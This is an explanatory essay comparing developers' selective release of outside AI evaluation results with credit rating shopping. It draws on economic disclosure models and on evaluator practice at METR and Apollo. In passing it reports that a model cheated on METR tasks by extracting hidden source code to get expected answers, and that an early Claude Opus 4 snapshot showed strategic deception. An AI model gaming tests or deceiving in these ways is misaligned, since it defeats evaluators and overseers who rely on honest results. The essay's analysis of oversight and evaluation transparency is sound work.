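# Selective release of commissioned AI evaluation results, compared with unpublished preliminary credit ratings

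## Who arranges credit ratings and AI evaluations, and what stays unpublished

Selective release means publishing some results and withholding others because of their content. In artificial intelligence, the concern is about outside evaluations, which are tests of a model by a body other than its developer. The developer usually has to agree to these tests and can often keep the results from the public. Credit ratings are an older case. A company that wants to sell bonds can ask several rating agencies what grade they would give, hire those that offer the highest grades, and never mention the others. Investors then get too favorable a picture of the bonds, even if every opinion they see is sincere. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far AI developers do anything similar, because an unpublished evaluation may leave no public trace.

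### How an issuer gets a rating

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower, or issuer, takes money now and promises interest and repayment on set dates, and a buyer mainly wants to know whether the issuer will keep that promise. A securitisation turns a pool of existing loans into bonds. For example, a bank sells several thousand mortgages to a company that exists only to hold them. The company pays for them by issuing bonds, and the homeowners' monthly payments go to the bondholders. The bonds usually come in layers. Losses from missed payments fall on the bottom layer first, so the top layer can be far safer than a typical mortgage in the pool. The arranger can adjust the thickness of the bottom layer until the top one earns the rating it wants, so it has good reason to consult the rating agencies before settling the deal.

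Rating agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch judge the risk that a debt won't be paid and express it in letter grades that run down from AAA. Investors rely on these grades, and regulators have too. In *SEC Amends Rules Related to Credit Rating Agencies*, the lawyer James Morphy dates the use of ratings in the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to 1975. When he wrote, in 2009, ratings from officially recognised agencies helped to determine which securities a money market fund could hold. Under such rules, a poor grade bars some investors from buying an issuer's securities.

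Issuers pay for most credit ratings. Until about 1970, the agencies sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals. The usual explanation for the change is that subscribers could photocopy the ratings for other investors, who then had no reason to subscribe. An issuer still has to pay, because it needs a rating for its own bonds. Charging the issuer also lets everyone else read the rating for free. The drawback is that the issuer chooses and pays the agency that rates it.

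Before an issuer hires an agency to publish a rating, it can ask for a preliminary or indicative rating, which tells it the grade the agency would assign and may be given orally. In 2009 the SEC proposed that issuers disclose their preliminary ratings. Morphy reports that its definition included "any oral or other indications of a potential rating or range of ratings". The definition also covered an agency's view of a securitisation's structure before anyone had chosen the loans.

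According to the law firm Cooley, the SEC was concerned that an issuer could solicit a preliminary rating, think it too low, go to another agency and disclose only the most favourable result. This practice, called rating shopping, can mislead investors even when every agency is honest, because honest agencies disagree and investors see only the highest rating. In catering, an agency loosens its own judgement to win or keep a client. An investor who sees a single high rating cannot tell whether it reflects shopping, catering or a sound bond.

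In this comparison with AI, a shadow rating is a preliminary rating that is never published. In finance, the term can also mean a rating that an agency assigns confidentially, or a grade estimated with a statistical model for a borrower that has no agency rating.

### Who tests AI models from outside

An AI evaluation measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network or whether it deceives the people overseeing it. Developers' own staff do much of this testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, describes three roles for outsiders: checking the developer's tests by repeating them or reviewing the methods, testing the model with their own methods, and providing expertise the developer lacks. Experts in the third role typically design tests for internal use, so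 the lack of a published report from them is not a sign of concealment.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT has used external evaluators. Outside groups ran their own tests of GPT-5, including tests of hacking ability, deception and laboratory planning. For gpt-oss, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, OpenAI instead asked outsiders to review its methods, because the experiments were too large for most of them to repeat.

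Readers usually find the results of outside evaluations in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, covers three models, all of which OpenAI treats as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The developer writes the card and includes summaries of the outside evaluations. Some evaluators also publish their own longer reports.

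METR and Apollo Research are two evaluators that come up often. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* page lists contributions to 16 system cards between August 2024 and July 2026: 12 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and one from Meta.

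Governments also test models. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists nine countries and the European Union as members of the network. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that outside checks on companies' claims get their legitimacy from independence, including independence in choosing which risks to test. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page of that name. In June 2026 it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports that the centre announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

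When the tester is a government body, officials may also influence what is published. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that the American centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, the most advanced ones. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's ties to the White House had grown closer still, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If there was an order to stop publishing, it did not stop all publication, as NIST has since posted an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

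### Access, engagements and payment

An evaluator can buy access to a model on sale like any other customer, or run a model on its own machines if the weights are downloadable. An unreleased model normally sits on the developer's computers, so outsiders cannot test it until the developer gives them access. Several companies have done so, but Apollo Research describes this access as voluntary.

METR's record fits that pattern. Its website lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels 12 of them partnerships with a developer. The other three, done without company involvement, cover models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose developers release weights for download.

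Evaluators may want more access than customers get, even when a model is about to go on sale. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, METR (2026) received both a "railfree" version and the final one, along with the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says more broadly that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

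A developer may engage an evaluator without any result being published. In February 2026, for example, Apollo Research looked at a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give any formal assessment. Readers know about this engagement because Apollo lists it publicly, but they can't count on such disclosure in general. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy under which only the researchers directly involved know which developer it is working with on an unreleased model. Readers therefore can't tell much from a list of published evaluations about how many were started.

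A commissioned evaluation is an assessment that an outside body carries out with the developer's agreement, whether or not the developer pays for it. METR takes no compensation for this work and is funded mainly by donations, though it accepts access and a significant quantity of free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter use of a model. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price and refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, asks for funding in some engagements and refuses it in others, and discloses which in its public reports.

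OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and it also rules out payment that depends on results. It counts credits for using its models as compensation. METR's free tokens would count under that definition, but METR treats them separately. This difference is partly about wording, but it matters when classifying evaluators as paid or unpaid. Even a donor-funded evaluator depends on the developer for access to the model before release, which it cannot buy elsewhere.

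### What can be selected

Selection can occur in the choice of evaluator, test, model version, findings to include in a report, or release date. Some of these choices come before anyone has a result. A developer that picks an evaluator it expects to be lenient may skew what readers learn, but it has not withheld any results. Release is selective when the developer already has results and chooses which to publish based on their content. This distinction is hard for readers to apply because they seldom know what the developer had already seen when it chose.

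The latest work on an Anthropic model that Apollo lists is its February 2026 engagement on Claude Opus 4.6. METR lists a partnership on Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic may have stopped asking Apollo for evaluations, or Apollo may have declined again. Nothing in the two lists suggests a hidden result, but they aren't enough to rule one out.

The same model can look weak or strong depending on how it is tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI evaluation on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A report that gave only the 10-million-token results could be accurate and still lead readers to underestimate the model. The developer does not always decide what is tested.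 METR chose to focus on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment (whether its aims and conduct match what people intend), because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models.

Developers save many versions of a model during training, and outside evaluators may test one that differs from the released product. In May 2025, Apollo Research reported that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. That finding became public, but if Anthropic had commissioned a second test on a later version and published only that one, customers would have learned about a model closer to the product but not about the earlier problem. Apollo also argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

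METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, when it discarded the affected attempts. METR published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement. Publishing only the lowest would have made the model look much less capable. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, but METR did not change its conclusions because of the review.

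Under contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, a model's outputs are confidential if the model is still unreleased on the evaluator's proposed publication date. An evaluator with a troubling result on a postponed model would then need OpenAI's written permission to publish it. Such a term has an ordinary commercial purpose, since an early report could reveal an unannounced product, but it also gives the developer a say over when readers learn the result.

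## How an issuer can drop an unfavourable rater before anything is published

A bond issuer has not usually needed a contract clause to keep an unfavourable opinion from readers, because a rating agency it didn't hire would usually publish nothing.

### From a proposed deal to a published rating

A bank that wants to turn a pool of mortgages into bonds drafts a deal that sets out the kinds of loans in the pool and the thickness of each layer of bonds. It sends the draft to three agencies, and each gives a preliminary rating. Two of them might rate the top layer AAA, while the third might want a thicker bottom layer first.

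The bank can now change the deal, for instance by thickening the bottom layer or replacing the weakest loans, and ask the third agency again. Or it can leave the deal as it is and hire the other two. Only the hired agencies publish, so investors then see two AAA ratings and don't learn that a third agency gave an opinion. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged that there was a lot of rating shopping and that the market didn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals". *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes the remark from a 2008 newspaper report.

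If the bank only dropped the third agency, the agency's unfavourable first opinion applies to the bond on sale, but if the bank made the top layer safer, that opinion was about a different bond and is weak evidence about this one. Investors may not be able to tell which the bank did. In February 2009 the SEC barred officially recognised agencies from rating a deal if they had made recommendations about its structure, but an issuer can still learn a lot by submitting one draft after another.

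A dropped agency may still publish its opinion, since agencies sometimes issue unsolicited ratings, which nobody has hired them to give. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) model a market that allows this and find that an unfavourable unsolicited rating improves an agency's reputation, because it shows investors that the agency resists the temptation to inflate. Unsolicited ratings in their model are lower than solicited ones because issuers solicit all the favourable ratings, not because agencies bias the unsolicited ones downward. But Bolton and colleagues leave unsolicited ratings out of their model because they consider them extremely rare in practice.

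### Fees that depended on being hired

A 2008 SEC staff report, which Bolton and colleagues quote, found that an agency typically collected its fee only if it issued the rating. An issuer could therefore gather several preliminary ratings and pay only for the ones it used. If it dropped an agency for being too strict, that agency earned nothing for the analysis it had done.

The agency could lose later business too, because a few banks arranged most of the deals. In one SEC sample of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) cites a press report that Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards. This is a single case, and other factors may have contributed, but an agency would have had this kind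 of loss in mind when a client disliked a preliminary rating.

In June 2008 the three largest rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge issuers of structured products, such as securitisations, for the initial review. The agreement did not rule out a further fee on publication. Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that upfront fees reduce the incentive to shop for ratings without removing it. The issuer now pays for each extra opinion, but a higher rating on a large bond issue can easily be worth more than the fee. Bolton and colleagues warn that an agency whose fee is guaranteed has less reason to do careful work.

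### How honest opinions produce a biased score

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency gives its honest opinion. Suppose a bond's true quality is 50 on a scale where higher means safer, and each agency's score is 50 plus an error. The errors are independent, average zero, and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of scores fall between 40 and 60. An issuer that asks one agency for a score and always publishes it will publish 50 on average.

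Now let the issuer ask two agencies and publish the higher score. Two such scores differ by about 11.3 points on average. The higher one lies half that distance above their midpoint, and the midpoint averages 50, so the published score averages about 55.6. The average rises further as the issuer asks more agencies:

| Opinions sought | What the issuer publishes | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
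| 1 | The only score | 50.0 |
| 2 | The highest | 55.6 |
| 3 | The highest | 58.5 |
| 5 | The highest | 61.6 |
| 5 | The average of the two highest | 58.3 |

A second published rating is less reassuring than it looks, because the best two scores out of five are almost as inflated as the best one out of three. Readers also cannot detect the problem by looking for erratic results, because selection makes published scores more consistent. A single score has a standard deviation of 10, while the best of five has a standard deviation of about 6.7.

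Real agencies share data and methods, so their errors are correlated. An error they all share moves every score together, so the issuer can't gain from it by choosing among them. If the correlation between any two agencies' errors is 0.5, the highest of five scores averages 58.2 instead of 61.6.

A reader who knows how many opinions the issuer sought can correct for the selection without seeing the unpublished scores. Suppose the published score is 62. If the issuer asked only one agency, 62 is a fair estimate of the bond's quality. If 62 is the best of two scores, the reader should subtract 5.6 and estimate about 56. The estimate falls to about 54 for the best of three and 50 for the best of five.

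A reader who doesn't know how many agencies an issuer asked can only apply an average correction. If half of all issuers ask one agency and half ask five, the average inflation is 5.8 points. Subtracting 5.8 from every published score gets the market as a whole about right, but on average it leaves issuers that asked one agency 5.8 points too low and those that asked five 5.8 points too high.

A reader would need to know how the issuer decided to stop as well as how many agencies it asked, because the subtraction assumes that the issuer fixed the number of agencies in advance and then published the best score. Some issuers may instead stop at the first score they like. If an issuer keeps asking until it gets a score above 60, the score it publishes for this bond averages 65.3, whether it came from the first agency or the fourth.

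### Complex bonds and disagreement among agencies

The inflation in this example is proportional to how much the agencies disagree. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the best of five scores averages only 51.2, and an issuer might decide the extra opinions aren't worth the trouble.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, use this selection to explain inflated ratings. Each agency in their model gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. The issuer observes several ratings, discloses only the most favourable, and then auctions the asset. The issuer has little reason to shop when the asset is simple, because the agencies' ratings are similar, but shopping becomes worthwhile once the asset is complex enough for the ratings to differ sufficiently.

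Skreta and Veldkamp wanted to explain why, if issuer payment and shopping caused inflated ratings, the inflation took so long to appear. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the financial crisis. They argue that issuers had little incentive to shop until assets became more complex. This explanation does not require any agency to have become less honest. Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, finds the signs of shopping strongest among complex bonds, which fits their account.

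The model works only if investors fail to allow for the selection, as Sangiorgi and Spatt point out. That is a strong assumption about professionals, though perhaps less so for a new kind of security that few of them know how to value for themselves.

### Investors who take ratings at face value

Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the incentives of issuers and agencies, and trusting ones, who believe whatever rating they see and keep their original opinion if they see none. A trusting investor need not be foolish. One example in the paper is a pension fund manager who has little reason to check a rating because their pay depends only slightly on how the investments turn out. Rules that restrict a manager to highly rated bonds could have the same effect.

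In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. Each agency receives a signal of the investment's quality that is right more often than not, and posts a fee, which the issuer pays only if it publishes the agency's report. Investors will buy a small amount of an investment they think is bad, but will buy more only if they have reliable evidence that it is good.

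Suppose each signal is right 80% of the time and both agencies report honestly. They will disagree about 32% of the time. When they do, the two reports cancel out and the chance that the investment is good is back to 50%. The issuer publishes only the favourable report. Trusting investors see it, put the chance at 80%, and buy the larger amount. Sophisticated investors realise that something is missing, but the issuer does better by setting a price that only the trusting ones will pay.

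With a single honest agency, the issuer has no favourable second report to show. It can withhold a bad report, and trusting investors will go on thinking the chance is 50% when it is really 20%, but even 50% is not enough to make them buy the larger amount.

Surprisingly, one honest agency therefore serves the market better in the model than two competing ones. The second agency produces more information, but it also gives the issuer more chances to find a favourable report. The result depends on having enough trusting investors, because nobody gains from shopping if every investor is sophisticated. It also depends on the single agency being honest, since two truthful agencies do better than one that inflates its ratings. If issuers had to buy reports from both agencies, the market would do as well as the agencies' accuracy allowed.

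The model also covers an issuer that changes the deal after a bad report. The issuer splits the investment into a senior and a junior part, keeps the junior part, and uses it to lower the senior part's risk of default just enough to get a good rating. Bolton and colleagues conclude that this split is pure waste because its only purpose is to win over trusting investors. Their conclusion is hard to apply to real deals because this version of the model assumes that every investor is trusting and leaves out other reasons to divide up risk, such as investors' different appetites for it.

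### Investors who know about shopping

In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, the agencies are honest, every investor understands that issuers shop for ratings, and the issuer starts out knowing no more about its project than anyone else. But investors can't see which agencies the issuer has contacted, and this alone is enough to bias the published ratings.

If investors could see which agencies an issuer had contacted, they would assume the worst about any rating it had bought and withheld, so the issuer would publish every rating it bought. When the contacts are hidden, investors who see a single high rating cannot tell whether the issuer asked only one agency or also asked a second and hid a low rating. An issuer that did ask only one agency has no way to prove it.

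Sangiorgi and Spatt's illustrative numbers give a sense of the damage. A project costs 1 and pays 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Four projects in ten are good, and each rating is right 90% of the time. A project with one high rating and no hidden ratings is worth about 1.71. If a second rating is low, the two cancel out and the project is worth 0.80, which is less than it costs, so an issuer that knows this should abandon it.

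In this equilibrium, issuers with one high rating seek a second 68% of the time, publishing it if it is high and hiding it if it is low. An investor who sees a single high rating must therefore allow for a 31% chance that the issuer is hiding a low one, and will pay about 1.43. An issuer hiding a low rating then goes ahead and sells something worth 0.80 for 1.43, while an issuer that never sought a second rating gets the same price for something worth 1.71. Investors pay the right price on average, just as the reader who subtracted 5.8 points from every score was right on average. But a project with a single published high rating fails about 29% of the time, compared with 14% if nothing were hidden.

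The main harm in this model is that bad projects get funded despite investors' scepticism. Producing the second rating is also wasteful, because it costs the agency 0.18 and would improve investment decisions by only about 0.04. The issuer wants it anyway because it can publish the rating if it helps and hide it otherwise.

Issuers may also shop in the opposite order, asking a second agency only when the first gives a low rating. Sangiorgi and Spatt find that this pattern can also be an equilibrium, and that some issuers again sell projects they know are not worth the cost. They add that issuers may be shopping even when their bonds carry two or three published ratings, since an issuer may buy extra ratings expecting to hide any bad ones, then publish them all because they turn out well.

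Keeping contacts between issuers and rating agencies hidden hurts issuers, because they can't commit themselves to stop shopping for ratings, and investors mark down their bonds accordingly. But in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, when each agency chooses whether to reveal its contacts, an agency can do better by keeping them secret and charging more, since issuers will pay extra for a rating they can hide. If that is right, the market may not become transparent by itself.

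The model has only two agencies and two grades, though a version with continuous scores gives similar results. It also assumes that investors know the fees and the accuracy of the ratings, which is a demanding assumption for a new kind of bond. Prices can help test this account against the one with trusting investors. Investors who understand shopping should pay less for a bond whose ratings look selected, while trusting investors should pay the full price.

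### Shopping and catering

The issuer can choose among opinions in this way even when every agency is honest. Catering is different because the agency changes its opinion to suit the issuer. Bolton and colleagues allow for both and give a simple condition for when an agency will inflate a rating.

If the agency's analysis points to a bad investment and it reports this, the issuer won't publish the rating and the agency earns no fee. If it calls the investment good, it collects the fee but risks its reputation should the investment default. It therefore inflates the rating when the fee is larger than the chance of default multiplied by the future profits it would lose. With a fee of $1 million, a 10% chance of default and $5 million of future profits at stake, the expected loss is $500,000, so the agency inflates. With $20 million at stake, the expected loss would be $2 million, so it would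 report truthfully. This condition assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied, which the paper calls somewhat extreme. If they often can't, the agency has less to lose by inflating.

The upfront fees in the New York agreement mainly address catering, because in the model an agency that gets the same fee whatever it reports has no reason to inflate its rating. The issuer can still ask several agencies for ratings and withhold the low ones, so Bolton and colleagues argue that regulators would also have to require the disclosure of every rating an issuer pays for.

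Revealing the dropped agencies, by contrast, tells readers about shopping but gives them no direct way to detect or correct inflated opinions. In the earlier example of a bond with a true score of 50, if each of five agencies adds 8 points to please the client, the highest of their scores averages 69.6. A reader who knows that the issuer asked five agencies will subtract 11.6 points for the selection and arrive at 58, which is still 8 points too high. Seeing all five scores wouldn't help either, since they also average 58.

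The two practices are connected, however. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009) notes that an agency may inflate its ratings because it knows the issuer will probably choose the most favourable agency. If disclosure made issuers less willing to drop a strict agency, agencies would risk less by being strict, and catering might decline as well. This indirect effect would depend on investors caring that an agency had been dropped. Disclosure would do little where every agency had already loosened its standards, because the issuer would have no strict agency to drop.

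## Why silence does not give a bad result away

In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, investors who knew that an issuer had bought a rating and withheld it would assume the worst about the rating. Economists call this reasoning unravelling, because anyone with good news would publish it and readers can therefore treat silence as bad news. If the same reasoning applied to AI evaluations, selective release would do little harm, because readers could roughly infer any result that was withheld.

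### The argument for full disclosure

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie about it, but may leave a box unlabelled or write only a minimum, such as "at least six". A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by saying so. For the same reason, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six. Since a vague label doesn't raise the price, the seller may as well state the true number.

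Suppose every AI developer has a test score between 0 and 1, all scores are equally likely, and each developer wants readers to think as well of its model as possible. If readers first assume that a silent developer has the average score of 0.5, every developer above 0.5 publishes. The remaining scores average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 publish too, and so on until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

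The argument holds even when the seller has no competitors and no reputation to protect. Grossman applies it to a monopolist that will never deal with the buyer again. But it does depend on three conditions.

Readers must be able to verify what the seller says. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model is safe is closer to the doctor's claim. A test score is easier to check, but it can depend heavily on the scoring rule, as METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

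The argument also requires that publishing do a developer little or no harm. Suppose publishing brings a loss of 0.05 on the same scale, perhaps because the report reveals something about an unreleased product. A developer will then publish only if its score beats the readers' estimate for silence by more than 0.05. Silent developers' scores average half the cut-off for publishing, so the cut-off is 0.1 and only the worst tenth stay silent. A small loss barely weakens the argument, and readers still know that the silent developers did badly.

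Finally, silence gives a bad result away only if readers know that the result exists. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If some sellers hadn't counted, an unlabelled box might still be full.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) makes this last assumption explicit. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but can't falsify any. He discloses everything if the buyer can verify his statements, including "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This works because the buyer knows how many pieces of data there are. Milgrom suggests studying the case where nobody can verify how many the salesman has, but does not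 pursue it.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review research on healthcare, education, finance and other fields, and report that sellers often do not disclose what the unravelling argument predicts they will. This can have several causes, but for commissioned evaluations the most obvious is that readers seldom know who has a result.

### When readers can't tell who has a result

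*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why company managers may withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but wouldn't change the company's future earnings. Investors in the model can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report, so managers with bad news can stay silent without giving it away. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends the model.

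In an AI version, a developer has a test result with probability p, and readers know p but not which developers have results. The model's quality is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the test measures it exactly, and whether a developer has a result doesn't depend on it. Let t be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent.

The silent developers are a mixture. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and their quality averages 1/2. Another share, pt, have results below t, which average t/2. Readers who see only silence will therefore estimate quality at

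[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt].

A developer with a score of exactly t gets the same estimate either way, so this expression must equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p.

*Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) sets out Jung and Kwon's general condition, which gives the same equation when quality is uniformly distributed.

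If three-quarters of developers have a result, t is 1/3. A quarter of all developers are silent because they have no result, and another quarter because their score is below 1/3. Half of the silent developers are therefore withholding a low score, and a reader cannot tell which ones.

The unravelling starts as before but soon stops. If readers assume that silent developers have an average quality of 0.5, developers above 0.5 publish, and the average among those still silent falls to 0.35. Developers between 0.35 and 0.5 then publish too, which lowers the average to about 0.334. It can't fall below 1/3, because developers with no result stay silent and keep the average up.

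| Developers with a result | Lowest score published | Developers who stay silent | Silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.46 | 87% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As testing spreads, silence becomes more suspicious, and a smaller share of tested developers can use it to conceal a bad result. But even when 99% of developers have a result, one in eleven of those tested withholds it.

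Readers are right on average, as they were in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, but wrong about particular developers. With p at 3/4, they value every silent developer at 1/3, although untested developers average 1/2 and those hiding a result average 1/6. Hiding therefore lowers the valuation of untested developers, which can't prove that they have no result to hide.

In principle, an outsider could estimate the number of hidden results from the share of developers who are silent. If half of all developers were silent, the formula would imply that three-quarters had been tested. Similarly, in Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model, one can infer from share prices how likely a silent manager is to be informed. For AI, such an estimate would depend almost entirely on an assumed spread of quality, so it would be little better than a guess.

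Jung and Kwon describe a more practical sign of withholding. If investors learn bad news from another source, a manager may release a withheld result to show that things are not as bad as they fear. In the AI example, an incident might lower the value of silence from 0.33 to 0.2. A developer that had been hiding a score of 0.25 would then want to publish it. An old evaluation first published after an incident may therefore have been withheld, although readers would need to know when the work was done.

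### What changes when engagements are visible

If readers can see which developers engaged an evaluator, they can tell untested developers from tested ones that stay silent, even though developers may still withhold results. They value the untested ones at 1/2. The tested ones that stay silent have scores below 1/3, averaging 1/6, so those above 1/6 now do better by publishing. That lowers the average of those still silent, which leads more of them to publish, and the average keeps falling towards zero. Unravelling therefore works among tested developers as Grossman described, without any duty to publish results.

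This remedy depends on each visible engagement having produced a result. Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, ended without a formal assessment. If one engagement in ten ended that way and readers couldn't tell which, the 90% row of the table would apply to the visible engagements, and developers with scores below 0.24 could still withhold them without being distinguishable from the inconclusive cases. Disclosing whether the evaluator reached a finding, as well as whether a developer engaged it, would help.

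The number of results matters too. One visible engagement may cover dozens of tests, so readers who know only that it took place cannot verify how many results there are, like buyers facing the salesman in Milgrom's example.

### Developers may avoid testing

The main objection to requiring developers to disclose results is that they may stop looking for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) models a firm that can pay to find out how much harm its product may do. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish good news and withhold bad news. Its silence will make buyers only somewhat suspicious, since it may never have investigated. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm can't withhold bad news, so the information is worth less to it and fewer firms pay to get it.

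Under a duty to disclose, some firms that would have investigated and published a favourable result never investigate, so buyers could lose good news as well as bad. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because a duty to disclose makes better use of the information firms have but leaves them with less of it.

In the uniform example, when engagements are hidden and p is 3/4, a developer that skips the test gets an estimate of 1/3. One that takes it gets its own score or 1/3, whichever is higher, which averages 5/9. The test is therefore worth paying up to 0.22 for. When results must be published, tested and untested developers both average 1/2, so even a cheap test isn't worth taking. Making engagements visible also removes the incentive to test, because unravelling then leads developers to disclose every result.

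Testing stops completely in this example only because it leaves out other reasons to test. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must disclose can still set a better price once it knows the risk, so some firms keep testing. AI developers may also want to find faults they can fix.

A disclosure rule could deter some testing and still leave readers better informed. Their ignorance can be measured by the average squared gap between their estimate and the true quality. With hidden engagements and p at 3/4, this average is 1/27. If every result is published, only the untested developers contribute to it, and it stays below 1/27 as long as more than 5/9 of developers are still tested. The rule could therefore deter about a quarter of the tests before readers ended up worse informed. That proportion is specific to this example, but it shows that a modest drop in testing would not be enough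 to make the rule a mistake.

Economists have reached different conclusions about the objection because they make different assumptions about why firms test. According to Polinsky and Shavell, testing is free in a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite, so firms test and disclose everything even when they don't have to. In Farrell's 1986 model, testing is costly and a duty to disclose may reduce it. Testing is also costly in Shavell's 1994 model, but mandatory disclosure is always better there. Sellers in that model capture all the benefit that buyers get from the product, so they have the right incentive to investigate. Shavell's more favourable conclusion is hard to rely on here because an AI developer probably doesn't capture all the benefit of a safety test, since part of it goes to people who never pay for the AI.

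Liability can also change the answer. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules become equivalent if a firm must compensate buyers for any harm its product does, because buyers then no longer care how risky the product is. This would not hold for harm too large for a developer to pay for.

Partial enforcement involves the same trade-off. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that risks detection and a fine if it withholds a finding. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the firm from investigating, so the best policy may leave some selective reporting in place.

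Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm knows nothing special about its own product until it pays to investigate. Leading AI developers do much of their own testing, so they often have a fair idea of what an outside evaluator will find, which weakens the objection considerably. Suppose readers know that each developer already knows its score, and that a visible outside test costs 0.05. Readers will then hold it against a developer if it avoids the test. By the same arithmetic as for the cost of publishing, only developers with scores below 0.1 avoid it. The objection is more serious for risks that a developer can't assess in-house, for example because the assessment requires classified knowledge or rare expertise.

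### Developers may choose easier evaluators

A developer that still wants an evaluation might respond to visibility by choosing a less demanding evaluator. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) study this kind of choice among certifiers (bodies that vouch for quality, such as academic journals and rating agencies). They ask why most certifiers don't reveal whom they have turned down.

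In their model, a seller doesn't know whether its product is high or low quality. It can apply first to a demanding certifier, which approves only high quality, and turn to an easier one if rejected, or it can go straight to the easier one, which approves both. If rejections are secret, buyers who see the easier certificate suspect an earlier rejection. That suspicion lowers the certificate's value, which encourages other sellers to try the demanding certifier first.

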